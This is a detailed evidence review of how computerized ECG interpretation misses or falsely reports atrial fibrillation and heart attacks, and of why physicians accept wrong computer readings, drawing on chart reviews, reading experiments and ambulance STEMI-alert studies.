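Of the three main chart reviews, only the one by Bae and colleagues could find cases the computer missed, because they reread every ECG. The other two started with ECGs on which the computer had reported atrial fibrillation. In Bae's study, the computer missed atrial fibrillation on 119 of the 959 ECGs that showed it, a sensitivity of 88%, and it missed the condition more often than it falsely reported it. A literature summary quoted on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog gives sensitivities of 71% in Shah and Rubin's study and 90.8% in the study by Poon, Okin and Kligfield, who excluded patients with pacemakers from that calculation.

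When the computer missed atrial fibrillation, it usually reported sinus tachycardia (a fast sinus rhythm) or another fast rhythm from above the ventricles. Misses were more common when the heart was beating fast or the atrial activity was faint. At 150 beats a minute, the average interval between beats is only 400 milliseconds, so the differences between intervals are small. Programs can also misread coarse fibrillation. Kraik and colleagues show the ECG of a 70-year-old woman whose coarse fibrillation the computer reported as sinus rhythm with two kinds of heart block.

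Pacemakers make atrial fibrillation easier to miss. When a pacemaker drives the ventricles at a fixed rate, the QRS complexes are evenly spaced even if the atria are fibrillating. This leaves the program and the physician without the irregular spacing that is the most obvious sign of atrial fibrillation. Poon and colleagues found that the program failed to report an evident underlying rhythm, such as sinus rhythm or atrial fibrillation, in 138 of 343 patients with pacemakers (40%).

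*Computer often fails to diagnose atrial fibrillation in ventricular paced rhythm*, another post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, describes an elderly man with a pacemaker who had a massive stroke. Two of his earlier ECGs probably showed atrial fibrillation. On one, the computer reported that a pacemaker was driving the atria, and the physician confirmed this although the tracing had no atrial pacing spikes. On the other, neither the computer nor the physician named any atrial rhythm. He never received the diagnosis. The post plausibly attributes the stroke to the missed atrial fibrillation, but a single case can't show that an anticoagulant would have prevented it.

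A missed case is also less likely to be discovered than a false report. The pharmacist, the anticoagulation service or the next physician can question an unnecessary prescription. When the computer misreads atrial fibrillation as "sinus tachycardia", there is no such prescription to question, and the patient may not have another ECG until the next symptom.

### What the physician would have concluded without the computer

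Some of the 36 errors that the Swedish physicians accepted would have occurred without the computer reading, but the records can't show how many. If physicians reading without help would have mistaken 20% of the 77 ECGs for atrial fibrillation, the computer caused a net 21 of the 36 errors. If they would have mistaken 35%, roughly the rate at which the residents in Tsai's study made the same errors as the computer without seeing its readings, it caused a net nine. Neither percentage is an estimate for the Swedish study, which had different tracings and physicians, but the gap between the two results shows that the acceptance rate is a poor measure of how many errors the computer caused. The reasons for corrections are just as unclear, since a physician may reject "atrial fibrillation" because of the tracing or because an ECG from the week before was normal.

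Reviews that start with false readings also leave out the benefit of correct ones. The Swedish program correctly reported atrial fibrillation or flutter in 899 patients. If physicians without the computer would have missed the rhythm in more than 1.3% of them, the program prevented at least 12 missed diagnoses, no fewer than the number of patients given unnecessary anticoagulants. Many of the 899 had probably already been diagnosed, so a missed reading would not have changed their treatment. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to withhold the computer reading from some physicians in real care and compare patients' outcomes.

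## Why readers accept a wrong statement and which readers do so most

A physician who accepts a wrong computer reading may not have looked at the tracing, or may have studied it and found nothing that contradicted the computer. A reminder to check the tracing would help only if the physician hadn't looked.

There are four plausible explanations, and several can apply to the same physician. The first is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A physician who reads "atrial fibrillation" before looking at the tracing may interpret a few ambiguous bumps to fit that diagnosis. Second, a physician may stop searching the tracing once a diagnosis is available. Third, a physician may reasonably trust the computer because it is usually right. Fourth, some physicians examine the tracing but can't tell whether the diagnosis fits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)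 gives similar causes for automation bias in general: people overlook signs of an error, take mental shortcuts, or believe that the system's judgment is better than their own.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Readers who make their own diagnosis first follow the computer less |
| Shorter search | Readers who see a diagnosis spend less time on the parts of the tracing that matter |
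| Reasonable trust | Acceptance rises with the computer's accuracy and falls with the reader's |
| Inability to check | Readers accept wrong diagnoses, reject some right ones and can't tell when they are mistaken |

### Seeing the diagnosis before the tracing

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, tested whether it matters when readers see a computer's diagnosis. In Siena, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 ECGs with short case descriptions and received a diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI system. The investigators set this advice to be correct for 70% of the ECGs. They randomly assigned 21 readers to write their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, and 23 to see the advice together with the tracing.

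| | Novices' accuracy | Experts' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 45% | 66% |
| Own diagnosis first, then advice | 63% | 68% |
| Advice from the start | 83% | 82% |

Readers who saw the computer's diagnosis from the start scored 14 to 20 points higher than those who did not, which suggests that anchoring on it did not do more harm than good. The computer was right on 14 of the 20 ECGs, so a reader who copied every diagnosis would have scored 70%. To score 82%, readers had to answer correctly on at least 40% of the other six, so they accepted at most about 60% of the wrong diagnoses.

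Cabitza and colleagues did not expect this result, and there are two reasons to be careful with it. They report accuracy for right and wrong advice together, so wrong advice could still have lowered accuracy more when readers saw it first. The paper also reports 1,352 responses, but 44 readers answering every question would have given 2,180 diagnoses. If some readers stopped early, their scores depend more on the first five ECGs, for which the advice was always right.

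The readers who wrote their own diagnosis first seem to have anchored on it rather than on the advice. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, found that these 21 readers changed their diagnosis only 32% of the time when the advice contradicted it. The paper's odds ratios imply that they abandoned a right diagnosis for a wrong one in roughly a fifth of the cases where they could have, but kept a wrong diagnosis despite right advice in about half. A novice who is right 45% of the time does better to anchor on advice that is right 70% of the time, while a cardiologist who is nearly always right would do better to make a diagnosis before seeing the advice.

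Novotny and colleagues also favor anchoring as an explanation. The fellows in their study did better with four suggested diagnoses than with none, and the researchers attribute this partly to the absence of a single anchor. But one of the four was always right, so a fellow could improve by ruling out the implausible ones. This phase also came last, after the fellows had seen every tracing twice.

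### Where readers look

In the experiments by Hillson and by Brailer, physicians with computer readings spent about a quarter less time on each ECG. This fits the idea of a shorter search, but faster readings are not necessarily less accurate. *Exploring the Relationship Between Eye Movements and Electrocardiogram Interpretation Accuracy* (Davies, Brown and colleagues, 2016) tracked the eyes of 31 practitioners as they read 11 ECGs without computer readings. People who misread an ECG looked at its leads longer and more often than those who read it correctly. Some of the ECGs also showed lead V5 as a longer strip along the bottom for judging the rhythm. Those who got the diagnosis wrong looked at this strip for an average of 3.55 seconds, compared with 2.28 seconds for those who got it right.

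The eye movements of successful and unsuccessful readers also differed significantly on five of the 11 ECGs. On one showing a heart attack in the front and side walls of the heart, the successful readers moved their eyes more often among leads V1 to V4, where the ST elevation was greatest. Davies and colleagues suggest that good readers recognize a pattern quickly, while weaker ones have to search everything.

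The Würzburg experiment by Grundgeiger and colleagues comes closer to testing how a computer reading affects physicians' search of the tracing. A written diagnosis made physicians more accurate, but the share of viewing time they spent on the relevant segments barely changed, so they evidently didn't use the diagnosis to find the evidence for it. When the investigators marked the relevant segments instead, that share rose from 31% to 50%, but accuracy was 66%, not significantly higher than the 56% without help. The investigators found no correlation between time on the relevant segments and accuracy under any condition.

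Looking in the right place is therefore not enough if the physician can't interpret what is there. The experiment is weaker evidence against the idea that physicians search for less time, because it measured only how they divided their viewing time across the tracing. A physician could spend half as long on the whole tracing and still divide the time in the same way. Only 18 physicians had usable eye-tracking data. All the diagnoses they were shown were correct, so the experiment didn't test whether a wrong one would have made them look longer.

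### When it is reasonable to follow the computer

Suppose the computer reports atrial fibrillation and the physician, looking at the same tracing, thinks the patient doesn't have it. One of them must be right. If the computer is right about such statements with probability *c*, the physician reads such tracings correctly with probability *h*, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

chance that the computer is right = *c*(1 − *h*) / [*c*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *c*)].

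The table uses two values of *c* from earlier studies, 59% for rhythms other than sinus (Shah and Rubin) and 91% for atrial fibrillation or flutter (Swedish primary care). The first two values of *h* are the average scores of residents and cardiologists on test ECGs, and the third is hypothetical.

| Physician's accuracy | Computer right 59% of the time | Computer right 91% of the time |
|---|---|---|
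| 56% (residents) | 53% | 89% |
| 75% (cardiologists) | 33% | 77% |
| 95% | 7% | 35% |

A resident who disagrees with the more accurate program should usually accept its reading, though doing so will be a mistake about one time in nine. In a chart review, each of those mistakes looks like automation bias. A physician who is right 95% of the time should trust their own reading of the tracing over either program's. In practice, physicians and programs make some of the same mistakes, which makes it even more likely that the more accurate of the two is right when they disagree.

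Cardiologists describe their own decisions in much this way. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, surveyed 61 British consultants about AI tools in general. On average, they wanted to be 65% to 69% sure of their own diagnosis before disregarding a tool that contradicted it. That threshold rose by nearly eight percentage points with each step up on a five-point scale of confidence in AI. These are stated intentions, however, and many consultants wrote that they would settle a disagreement with another test or a second opinion.

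The trust people report doesn't always match what they do. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 265 doctors read chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from either an AI system or a colleague. The doctors reported more trust in the colleague, but their accuracy was similar with both. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), people had written all the advice, and wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. So trust in computers can't fully explain why wrong advice misleads doctors.

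Trust may also affect the decisions a physician makes after reading the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, a wrong computer reading changed the treatment residents recommended but did not measurably change how they interpreted the ECG. Anchoring on the printed diagnosis should have changed both, so the result fits better with residents treating the printout as a second opinion.

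### Whether readers can tell right from wrong

The Brno fellows accepted correct diagnoses far more often than wrong ones. The cardiology fellows accepted 89.6% of the correct diagnoses and 30.7% of the wrong ones, while the other fellows accepted 87.5% and 42.3%. Fellows who trusted every diagnosis would have accepted both kinds equally often, so both groups were checking the diagnoses against the tracings. The cardiology fellows seem to have been better at it.

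The Siena readers had more trouble. Each piece of advice they received came with a written explanation, which a cardiologist had deliberately made wrong or partly irrelevant for 40% of the ECGs. *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) reports that the readers didn't rate the correct explanations significantly higher than the faulty ones (p = 0.40). With 44 readers, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the difference should have been large if these cardiologists and cardiology residents could easily check an explanation.

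A physician who can't check a computer reading might at least recognize that they can't, and ask for help. Novotny and colleagues tested how well the Brno fellows judged their own answers by having them rate their confidence in each one from 1 to 10. The table gives the correlation between confidence and the quality of the answer, where 1 means that confidence ranked the answers perfectly and 0 means that it gave no indication of their quality.

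| | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis shown | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Right diagnosis shown | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wrong diagnosis shown | 0.12 | 0.15 |

(The text of the paper gives the overall correlation as "rho≈2", which must be a misprint, since a correlation can't exceed 1.) Even the highest of these correlations, 0.21, is weak, because the ranking by confidence accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranking by quality.

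Bond and colleagues conclude that a wrong diagnosis makes confidence a less reliable guide for both groups, which is true compared with no diagnosis. But among the non-cardiology fellows, the correlation was even lower after a right diagnosis than after a wrong one, so seeing any diagnosis may have weakened the correlation for them. The differences are small and may partly be due to chance.

Seeing a wrong computer diagnosis made fellows slightly less confident in their correct answers. When cardiology fellows answered correctly, their average confidence was 8.40 if the diagnosis they saw was right and 7.76 if it was wrong. For the other fellows, the averages were 7.47 and 7.05. The cardiology fellows were also more confident than the others when their answers were dangerously incorrect.

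In the 2017 regression, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.19. A fellow who was 50% likely to be right at a confidence of 5 would therefore be about 67% likely to be right at 9. Bond and colleagues also used the fellows' confidence, age, experience and specialty to try to predict which answers were correct. Their best model was right 64.67% of the time, less than seven percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. A hospital that asked for a second reading only when the physician felt unsure would miss many errors.

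### Expertise and knowing the patient

Trainees and non-cardiologists have a reputation for accepting more wrong computer readings. The explanations based on trust and on inability to check both predict this, because weaker readers have more reason to defer to the computer and are less able to find its mistakes.

The Siena readers fit the prediction about trust. Novices and experts began with similar trust in AI systems, but by the end only the novices' trust had risen significantly. Both reactions were sensible, because the advice was much more accurate than the novices' unaided readings (70% compared with 45%) but barely more accurate than the experts' (66%).

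*Accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation by cardiologists in the setting of incorrect computer analysis* (Anh, Krishnan and Bogun, 2006) compared how often physicians at work corrected false computer readings. Cardiologists treating the patient corrected 94%, other treating physicians corrected 71%, and cardiologists who overread the ECG without knowing the patient corrected 72%.

Among physicians who were treating the patient, cardiologists did 23 percentage points better than non-cardiologists. Among cardiologists, those treating the patient did 22 points better than those who weren't. Training in cardiology and knowledge of the patient therefore seem to matter about equally, and cardiologists who weren't treating the patient did no better than non-cardiologists who were.

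*Investigating the effect of clinical history before electrocardiogram interpretation* states that overreaders are more likely than primary readers to accept a wrong computer reading, perhaps because they lack information about the patient. In the figures from Anh and colleagues, this is true only when the primary reader is a cardiologist.

A treating cardiologist may remember a patient's normal ECG from last week, or can record another. The cardiologist also has to decide whether to prescribe an anticoagulant, which is a strong reason to look at the tracing again. An overreader may have a long list of tracings to sign and no treatment decisions to make. The study can't separate the effect of knowing the patient from the effects of these differences in responsibility and workload. Patients also were not randomly assigned to physicians, so the computer's errors on the cardiologists' own patients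 may have been easier to spot.

These results are also not independent of the chart review by Bogun and colleagues, because Anh and Bogun worked on both studies and the patients appear to overlap. Physicians in that review corrected the readings of 76% of the patients, which is consistent with these results if cardiologists were treating a little over a fifth of those patients.

Other evidence suggests that knowing about the patient helps, though less than the 22-point figure might imply. In *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation*, a short case description improved accuracy modestly. Residents gained the most, at a little over half a standard deviation. In an earlier eye-tracking study that Davies and colleagues describe, a brief history didn't change how readers looked at the ECG, so it may mainly help them judge what they see.

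Studies in other fields also suggest that experience considerably reduces the influence of wrong advice without eliminating it. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, a gap of 37 points. The gap among inexperienced radiologists was 60 points. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites work by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise their diagnosis when a decision support system disagreed with it.

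### Experience and editing at Cedars-Sinai

More experienced physicians might edit more reports if they accept fewer wrong computer readings. Chiu and colleagues compared original and final reports from Cedars-Sinai and found that physicians with less than 15 years' experience edited 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years edited 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years edited 28.4%. They describe an increasing trend with experience, but the most experienced group edited far less than the group with 16 to 23 years.

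The comparison is also a weak test of experience. Eight physicians had read so many ECGs that the researchers took a random sample of 10,000 from each, and these 80,000 make up half of the total. One physician who habitually rewords reports could shift the rate for a whole experience group. Personal habits clearly differed, since the eight busiest readers deleted 76.0% of the computer's statements about pacemakers, compared with 51.3% for their colleagues.

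The year of the ECG could also distort the comparison. The edit rate fell by more than half between 2011–12 and 2023, so if the less experienced physicians did more of their reading in recent years, their edit rate would be lower even if experience had no effect.

Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software explains the fall, but greater deference to the computer would produce the same pattern in these data. Bittencourt points out that users may rely more on a more accurate system. That would be reasonable by the calculation above, but physicians would then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

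The yearly figures show that a change of software version can't be the whole explanation. The edit rate did not fall steadily.

| Years | Reports edited | ECGs read by version 22 of the software |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 42.2% | fewer than 1% |
| 2013–14 | 30.9% | 44% |
| 2015–16 | 47.6% | 88% |
| 2017–18 | 39.4% | 72% |
| 2019–20 | 21.7% | 65% |
| 2021–22 | 25.6% | 49% |
| 2023 | 18.4% | 2% |

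Physicians edited version 22's reports less often in 2019–20 than in 2015–16. That version read most of the ECGs from 2015 to 2020, and the overall edit rate fell by more than half between the two periods. Other versions can't account for the whole drop. In 2015–16, physicians must have edited at least 41% of version 22's reports, even if they edited every report from the other versions. In 2019–20, they edited at most 33% of version 22's reports, even if every report they edited came from that version.

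A fall in the editing rate doesn't prove that physicians had become more deferential. Different physicians may have been reading the ECGs, the mix of patients may have changed, or the hospital may have discouraged cosmetic rewording, which also counted as editing. The rate could therefore fall without more errors getting through. To distinguish better software from greater deference, independent cardiologists would have to reread a random sample of ECGs from each period, including those with unedited reports. If physicians had become more deferential, they would have left a growing share of the computer's errors uncorrected.

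### How strong the case against trainees and non-cardiologists is

Trainees and non-cardiologists probably accept more wrong computer readings than cardiologists do when they have equal access to the patient. The best direct evidence is the 23-point difference that Anh and colleagues found, but their study was observational. Bond and colleagues conclude from the Brno experiment that less expert physicians are more affected, but the difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant. Judging from the p-value of 0.13, the experiment would have needed about 50 fellows in each group, instead of 15, to have a good chance of confirming a difference of that size. Both groups were also still in training, so the experiment provides little evidence about how either would compare with senior cardiologists.

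The evidence doesn't support treating a cardiologist's signature as a guarantee that the reading is correct. Anh and colleagues found that non-cardiologists missed 29% of false readings and that cardiologists who didn't know the patient missed 28%. If a non-cardiologist read each tracing first and such a cardiologist overread it later, about 8% of false readings would get past both, assuming their misses were unrelated. If the same difficult tracings misled both, the figure could be as high as 28%.

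## How computer readings miss heart attacks or raise false alarms

A physician who discovers a false reading of atrial fibrillation after a week can still stop the anticoagulant, but a heart attack leaves much less time to correct an error. The preferred treatment is angioplasty, in which a cardiologist passes a catheter into the blocked artery, opens the artery with a balloon and usually leaves a stent. Outside working hours, the hospital may have to call the catheterization team in from home. An ambulance monitor often gives the first warning that the team may be needed.

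### What the program looks for

Rule-based programs identify a STEMI by comparing the ST segment with set limits, as in the GE example. The ambulance software in the Rotterdam area, described in *e-Transmission of ECGs for expert consultation results in improved triage and treatment*, uses similar limits. In newer criteria, the limits for leads V2 and V3 depend on age and sex.

Every limit is a compromise between missing heart attacks and raising false alarms. Daya explains that the older two-millimeter limit for leads V1 to V3 was meant to prevent false alarms in young men with early repolarization. It also made programs less sensitive to anterior heart attacks than to inferior ones.

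Some programs add further conditions. The University of Glasgow's program compares the ST elevation with the height of the T wave and does not report a STEMI if the ratio is too low. This is presumably meant to exclude harmless elevation, which often comes with tall T waves. But unusually tall, broad T waves can also be the first sign of a blocked artery.

### Why a blocked artery can fall below the limits

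*Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* (Mashiah, Elbassel and Zornitzki, 2026) gives several reasons why a blocked artery may not produce enough ST elevation. One is that the circumflex artery supplies part of the back of the heart, and none of the standard electrodes is on the patient's back. A blockage there may lower the ST segment in V1 to V4 instead of raising it. Extra electrodes on the back can show the elevation, but only if someone suspects the problem and attaches them.

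An ECG recorded soon after the artery closes may show only the tall T waves. A clot can also partly dissolve and re-form, so the ST segment may be back near the baseline during the ten-second recording. In other patients, small connecting vessels keep some blood flowing to the muscle. Left bundle branch block and pacemakers also complicate the reading because they displace the ST segment even without a heart attack.

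Mashiah and colleagues define occlusion myocardial infarction as a heart attack from an artery that is blocked, intermittently blocked or recently reopened, in which prompt treatment may still save heart muscle. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition, and the definition used affects how common the condition appears. *Occlusion myocardial infarction in type I NSTEMI* examined heart attacks that did not meet the STEMI criteria (NSTEMI) and found a blockage in 31.3%. Under other published definitions, the share ranged from 20.3% to 32.1%.

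### Should occlusion replace STEMI as the trigger for treatment?

Supporters of the change argue that physicians should look for the blocked artery itself, using every sign on the ECG together with symptoms and other tests. Mashiah and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of three studies with 23,704 patients, in which ST elevation identified 43.6% of acute blockages, with a specificity of 96.5%. Looking for the wider set of signs identified 78.1%, with a specificity of 94.4%.

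The effect of that small loss of specificity depends on how many patients have a blockage. Mashiah and colleagues report a blockage in 1.9% of 24,511 consecutive emergency patients with chest pain. Applying the meta-analysis to 10,000 such patients gives these results.

| | ST elevation | Wider signs of occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked arteries found, of 190 | 83 | 148 |
| Blocked arteries missed | 107 | 42 |
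| False alarms among the other 9,810 | 343 | 549 |
| Positive predictive value | 19% | 21% |

The wider approach finds about 65 more blockages but raises about 206 more false alarms, or roughly three for each additional blockage. That seems worthwhile if a cardiologist can quickly dismiss most false alarms, but less so if each of them brings in a full team. The calculation may also make the wider approach look better than it is. In one of the main studies behind it, experts read the ECGs and a third of the patients had a blockage. Ordinary emergency physicians, whose patients have far fewer blockages, may do worse.

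Patients whose blockages don't meet the STEMI criteria wait longer for angioplasty. In *OMI/NOMI*, 110 of 143 patients whose blockages met the criteria (77%) had angioplasty within 12 hours, compared with 15 of 98 whose blockages did not (15%, though the paper says 11%). Fourteen of the 143 died (10%), compared with three of the 98 (3%). The patients who met the criteria had more ST elevation and probably had larger heart attacks, so the lower death rate in the other group doesn't show that waiting is safe.

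The main objection to replacing STEMI is that no trial has shown that doing so improves patients' outcomes. Several trials have tested earlier angiography in patients without STEMI. TIMACS and VERDICT found no significant overall benefit. Two others tested angiography within two hours and found mainly fewer new heart attacks or less recurrent ischemia, without a clear reduction in deaths. But these trials did not select patients with blocked arteries. Suppose a quarter of the participants had a blockage, and early treatment cut deaths by 20% in that quarter alone. If patients with and without a blockage were otherwise equally likely to die, total deaths would fall by only about 5%, which a trial could easily fail to detect.

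Studies of long-term survival have had conflicting results. *Acute Occlusion of the Infarct-Related Artery as a Predictor of Very Long-Term Mortality* followed 2,450 heart attack patients for a median of 4.7 years. Cardiovascular mortality was 14.8% with a completely blocked artery and 13.1% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Meta-analyses cited by Mashiah and colleagues found that NSTEMI patients with a blockage had larger heart attacks and worse outcomes than those without one. All of this evidence is observational and does not measure what faster treatment would have achieved.

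*Occlusion myocardial infarction in type I NSTEMI* concludes that existing rules may also be enough for physicians to identify many of these patients as very high risk in the emergency department. In the study, patients with a blockage more often had persistent pain, ST depression and high levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

Mashiah and colleagues reasonably regard occlusion as a promising addition to the STEMI criteria, not an established replacement. The criteria miss many blocked arteries, so it is worth calling a cardiologist about a suspicious ECG that doesn't meet them, but using the wider signs to trigger catheterization automatically would need a trial. The latest international definition of a heart attack doesn't settle the dispute. Nedungadi (2026), in *Top Things to Know*, summarizes its three types as primary, secondary and procedure-related, none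 of which depends on whether the artery is completely blocked.

### How accurate the programs are

A program can miss a blocked artery because the ECG doesn't meet the STEMI criteria, or because the program fails to recognize that it does. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog describes what looks like the second kind of error. A 29-year-old with chest pain and numb arms had an ECG that showed what the post calls an obvious inferior STEMI. The computer reading was "Probable LVH" (a thickened left ventricle) and "borderline ST elevation". An angiogram showed a blocked right coronary artery.

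Kraik and colleagues cite research in which programs missed between 22% and 42% of STEMIs. Bosson, Sanko and colleagues (2016) found a much lower rate in *Causes of Prehospital Misinterpretations of ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, the largest of the studies below, which covered a year of ECGs from Los Angeles Fire Department ambulances. The Glasgow program missed 47 of the 655 patients who needed emergency angiography (7%) and raised 585 false alarms.

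Bhalla and colleagues tested an older ambulance monitor in Ohio on 100 patients with STEMI and 100 without. According to NEJM Clinician, the computer reported a suspected heart attack for only 58 of the 100 with STEMI. In *The Comparison of Physician to Computer Interpreted Electrocardiograms on ST-elevation Myocardial Infarction*, Mawri, Michaels and colleagues (2016) looked back at 340 hospital patients with confirmed STEMI and found that the computer had missed 102 of them.

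Potter and colleagues evaluated a system in Montreal that called in the catheterization team based on the ambulance computer's reading alone. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that the system called in the team for 155 patients, 128 of whom had a final diagnosis of STEMI.

| Study | Program and sample | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosson and colleagues | Glasgow program, LIFEPAK 15; 44,611 ambulance patients | Hospital registry, with cardiologists reading unclear cases | 92.8% | 98.7% |
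| Bhalla and colleagues | LIFEPAK 12; 100 patients with STEMI, 100 without | Emergency department diagnosis, followed by catheterization | 58% | 100% |
| Mawri and colleagues | Hospital ECG software; 340 patients with STEMI | Confirmed STEMI treated with angioplasty | 70% | Not measured |
| Potter and colleagues | Ambulance software; 155 team activations | Final hospital diagnosis | Not measured | Not measured |

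### Why the results differ so much

The reference standard explains part of the variation. Bosson and colleagues relied on a registry of patients whom the ambulance or hospital had identified as having STEMI. If the computer gave no STEMI alert and the patient wasn't in the registry, they counted the reading as correct, even if the program and the clinicians had both missed a blocked artery. The 92.8% is therefore the program's sensitivity for STEMIs that somebody recognized. If STEMI criteria detect 43.6% of blockages and the program recognizes 92.8% of those, it would detect about 40% of all blockages.

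The count of false alarms also depended on the standard used to judge them. Bosson and colleagues first classified 711 alerts as false, then decided that 126 of these patients had ECGs that justified emergency angiography, even though the patients had not received it. Counting those alerts as correct raised the positive predictive value from 40% to 51%. That change might be acceptable for judging how well the software read the ECG, but not for counting blocked arteries. Expert opinion was not a firm standard either, since the three cardiologists who classified 437 unclear ECGs agreed unanimously on only 61% of them.

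How often an alert is correct depends just as much on which patients are tested. Los Angeles paramedics record ECGs for many complaints, and only 1.5% of the patients in the study needed emergency angiography, so a program with 98.7% specificity could be wrong in about half of its alerts. If about 6% had needed angiography, the same program would have been right in 83% of its alerts, the figure from Montreal. The gap between the two cities therefore doesn't show that one had better software.

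Half of the Ohio patients had STEMI, which is useful for measuring sensitivity but of little use for estimating false alarms in practice. The program raised no false alarms on 100 controls, but its true specificity could plausibly have been as low as 96%. At that specificity, it would have raised about 1,760 false alarms among the Los Angeles patients, three times as many as the Glasgow program did.

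The studies also treated unreadable ECGs differently. In Ohio, missed STEMIs were commonly labeled as having data too poor to interpret, according to Iftikhar, Bond and colleagues (2021) in *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation for Patients Referred to and Declined*. Bosson and colleagues excluded 1,046 patients whose ECGs had no reading because of missing leads or excessive artifact. They also chose an ECG without a quality warning where one was available. Some of the difference between 58% and 92.8% may therefore arise because the Ohio study counted uninterpreted ECGs as misses and Bosson and colleagues excluded them.

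Artifact caused 20% of the false alarms in Los Angeles, more than any other problem. Early repolarization accounted for 16% and probable inflammation of the heart or its lining for 13%. Among the 47 misses, 40% had borderline ST elevation below the program's limit, and 15% had tall T waves that reduced the ratio of ST elevation to T-wave height. Lowering the limits would catch some of these patients but also cause more false alarms from harmless ST elevation.

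A program's overall sensitivity can be high even if it misses many borderline heart attacks. The manufacturer ZOLL reports that its program's sensitivity for borderline STEMI is 37%, with a specificity of 99%. The same program's sensitivity would be much higher in a sample full of large, obvious STEMIs.

### Who can overrule an ambulance alert

In Los Angeles, an alert determines where the ambulance goes. When the monitor prints "MEETS ST ELEVATION MI CRITERIA", the crew treats the patient as a STEMI case, sends the ECG to a hospital that can perform angioplasty and calls ahead. Paramedics check the quality of the tracing. An emergency physician at the hospital then decides whether to call in the catheterization team, sometimes after consulting a cardiologist, so not all of the 585 false alarms, about 11 a week, led to a team being called in.

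In Rotterdam, if the software reports STEMI, the ambulance goes directly to a hospital that performs angioplasty, and the crew sends the ECG mainly for the patient's file. If the ECG does not meet the STEMI criteria but the ST segments deviate by a total of at least 800 microvolts, the crew must send it to a cardiologist or cardiology resident for interpretation. Patients with rhythm or conduction disorders normally go to a hospital without angioplasty, unless the crew strongly suspects a heart attack.

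McLaren describes a 60-year-old with chest pain and left bundle branch block. The computer missed signs of a blocked artery, but the ambulance crew took the patient straight to the catheterization laboratory, where an angiogram confirmed the blockage. A crew that had to follow the computer reading might have taken the patient elsewhere. A post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog about another heart attack suggests letting paramedics overrule the computer, which they evidently could not always do.

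Some systems call the team before anyone can review the computer's reading. The Montreal system worked this way, and Min, Ryu and colleagues (2014) describe a hospital that replaced activation by an emergency physician with a single page triggered by the ECG machine's STEMI reading. This change removes a possible delay but also the person who could stop a false alarm. Having specialists read the ECG remotely is a compromise. *Prehospital 12-Lead ECG Teletransmission in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a review, associates their readings with higher positive predictive values and fewer unnecessary activations.

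Iftikhar and colleagues studied a Northern Irish service in which paramedics describe the patient and ECG to a specialist nurse. The study covered 1,464 patients whom the service declined for emergency angioplasty. The computer had suggested an acute heart attack in 49.3% of them, but according to the paper, none had an acute STEMI.

The nurses and the computer agreed on only 54.1% of these patients, but that figure can't be applied to all referrals because the study left out accepted patients, many of whom presumably had obvious STEMIs that both the nurse and the computer recognized. The study also counted ST depression and inverted T waves as signs suggesting an acute heart attack, which helps explain why the nurses' own readings suggested a heart attack in 43.3% of the patients they declined.

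### What false alarms and misses lead to

A false alarm can send a patient past the nearest emergency department to a more distant hospital and bring staff in at night unnecessarily. Pilbery, Teare and colleagues (2016), in *The Recognition of STEMI by Paramedics and the Effect of Computer inTerpretation*, cite studies in which 20% to 31% of referrals for emergency angioplasty were false positives, and mention costs and staff burnout among the consequences. These rates include human misreadings, so they don't measure how many unnecessary referrals the software caused. A physician who looks at the ECG and cancels the call prevents most of these consequences.

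A patient can lose heart muscle when a heart attack is missed. McLaren describes a 50-year-old whose computer reading was "normal" despite signs of a blockage in the main artery at the front of the heart. The physician also missed the signs and monitored the patient's troponin. The patient had angioplasty 22 hours after arriving, and afterwards the heart pumped less strongly than normal.

A Canadian study of 51 hospitals suggests that such misses can be fatal. According to EMOttawa, patients whose ST elevation the local hospital missed were less likely to have treatment to reopen the artery. Their odds of dying within a year were 2.21 times as high, after adjustment for other known risks. The patients may still have differed in ways the adjustment didn't capture. The study compared hospitals' interpretations with a central laboratory's, so its results include missed diagnoses whether or not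 a computer contributed to them.

### Whether clinicians miss heart attacks because the software does

The accuracy studies show directly that programs miss heart attacks. But like the chart reviews of atrial fibrillation, they can't show what physicians would have concluded without the computer.

McLaren summarizes a study of patients for whom a hospital had activated its STEMI team. The computer had not reported STEMI on 44.6% of their first ECGs, and the hospital took longer to activate the team for those patients. The missing label may have slowed the physicians, but those ECGs were probably also harder to read, since about a quarter of all the first ECGs showed signs of a blocked artery without meeting STEMI criteria.

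Mawri and colleagues compared two periods at their hospital. A triage nurse reviewed the first ECG until June 2006, and from July 2006 an emergency physician reviewed it within ten minutes. The median time from arrival to angioplasty fell from 113 to 85 minutes, which they credit to the physicians' reviews. But the median time to calling the catheterization team fell by only three minutes, from 19 to 16. Most of the 28-minute improvement must have come after the ECG had been read and the team called. Other changes at the hospital between 2003 and 2009 could explain it.

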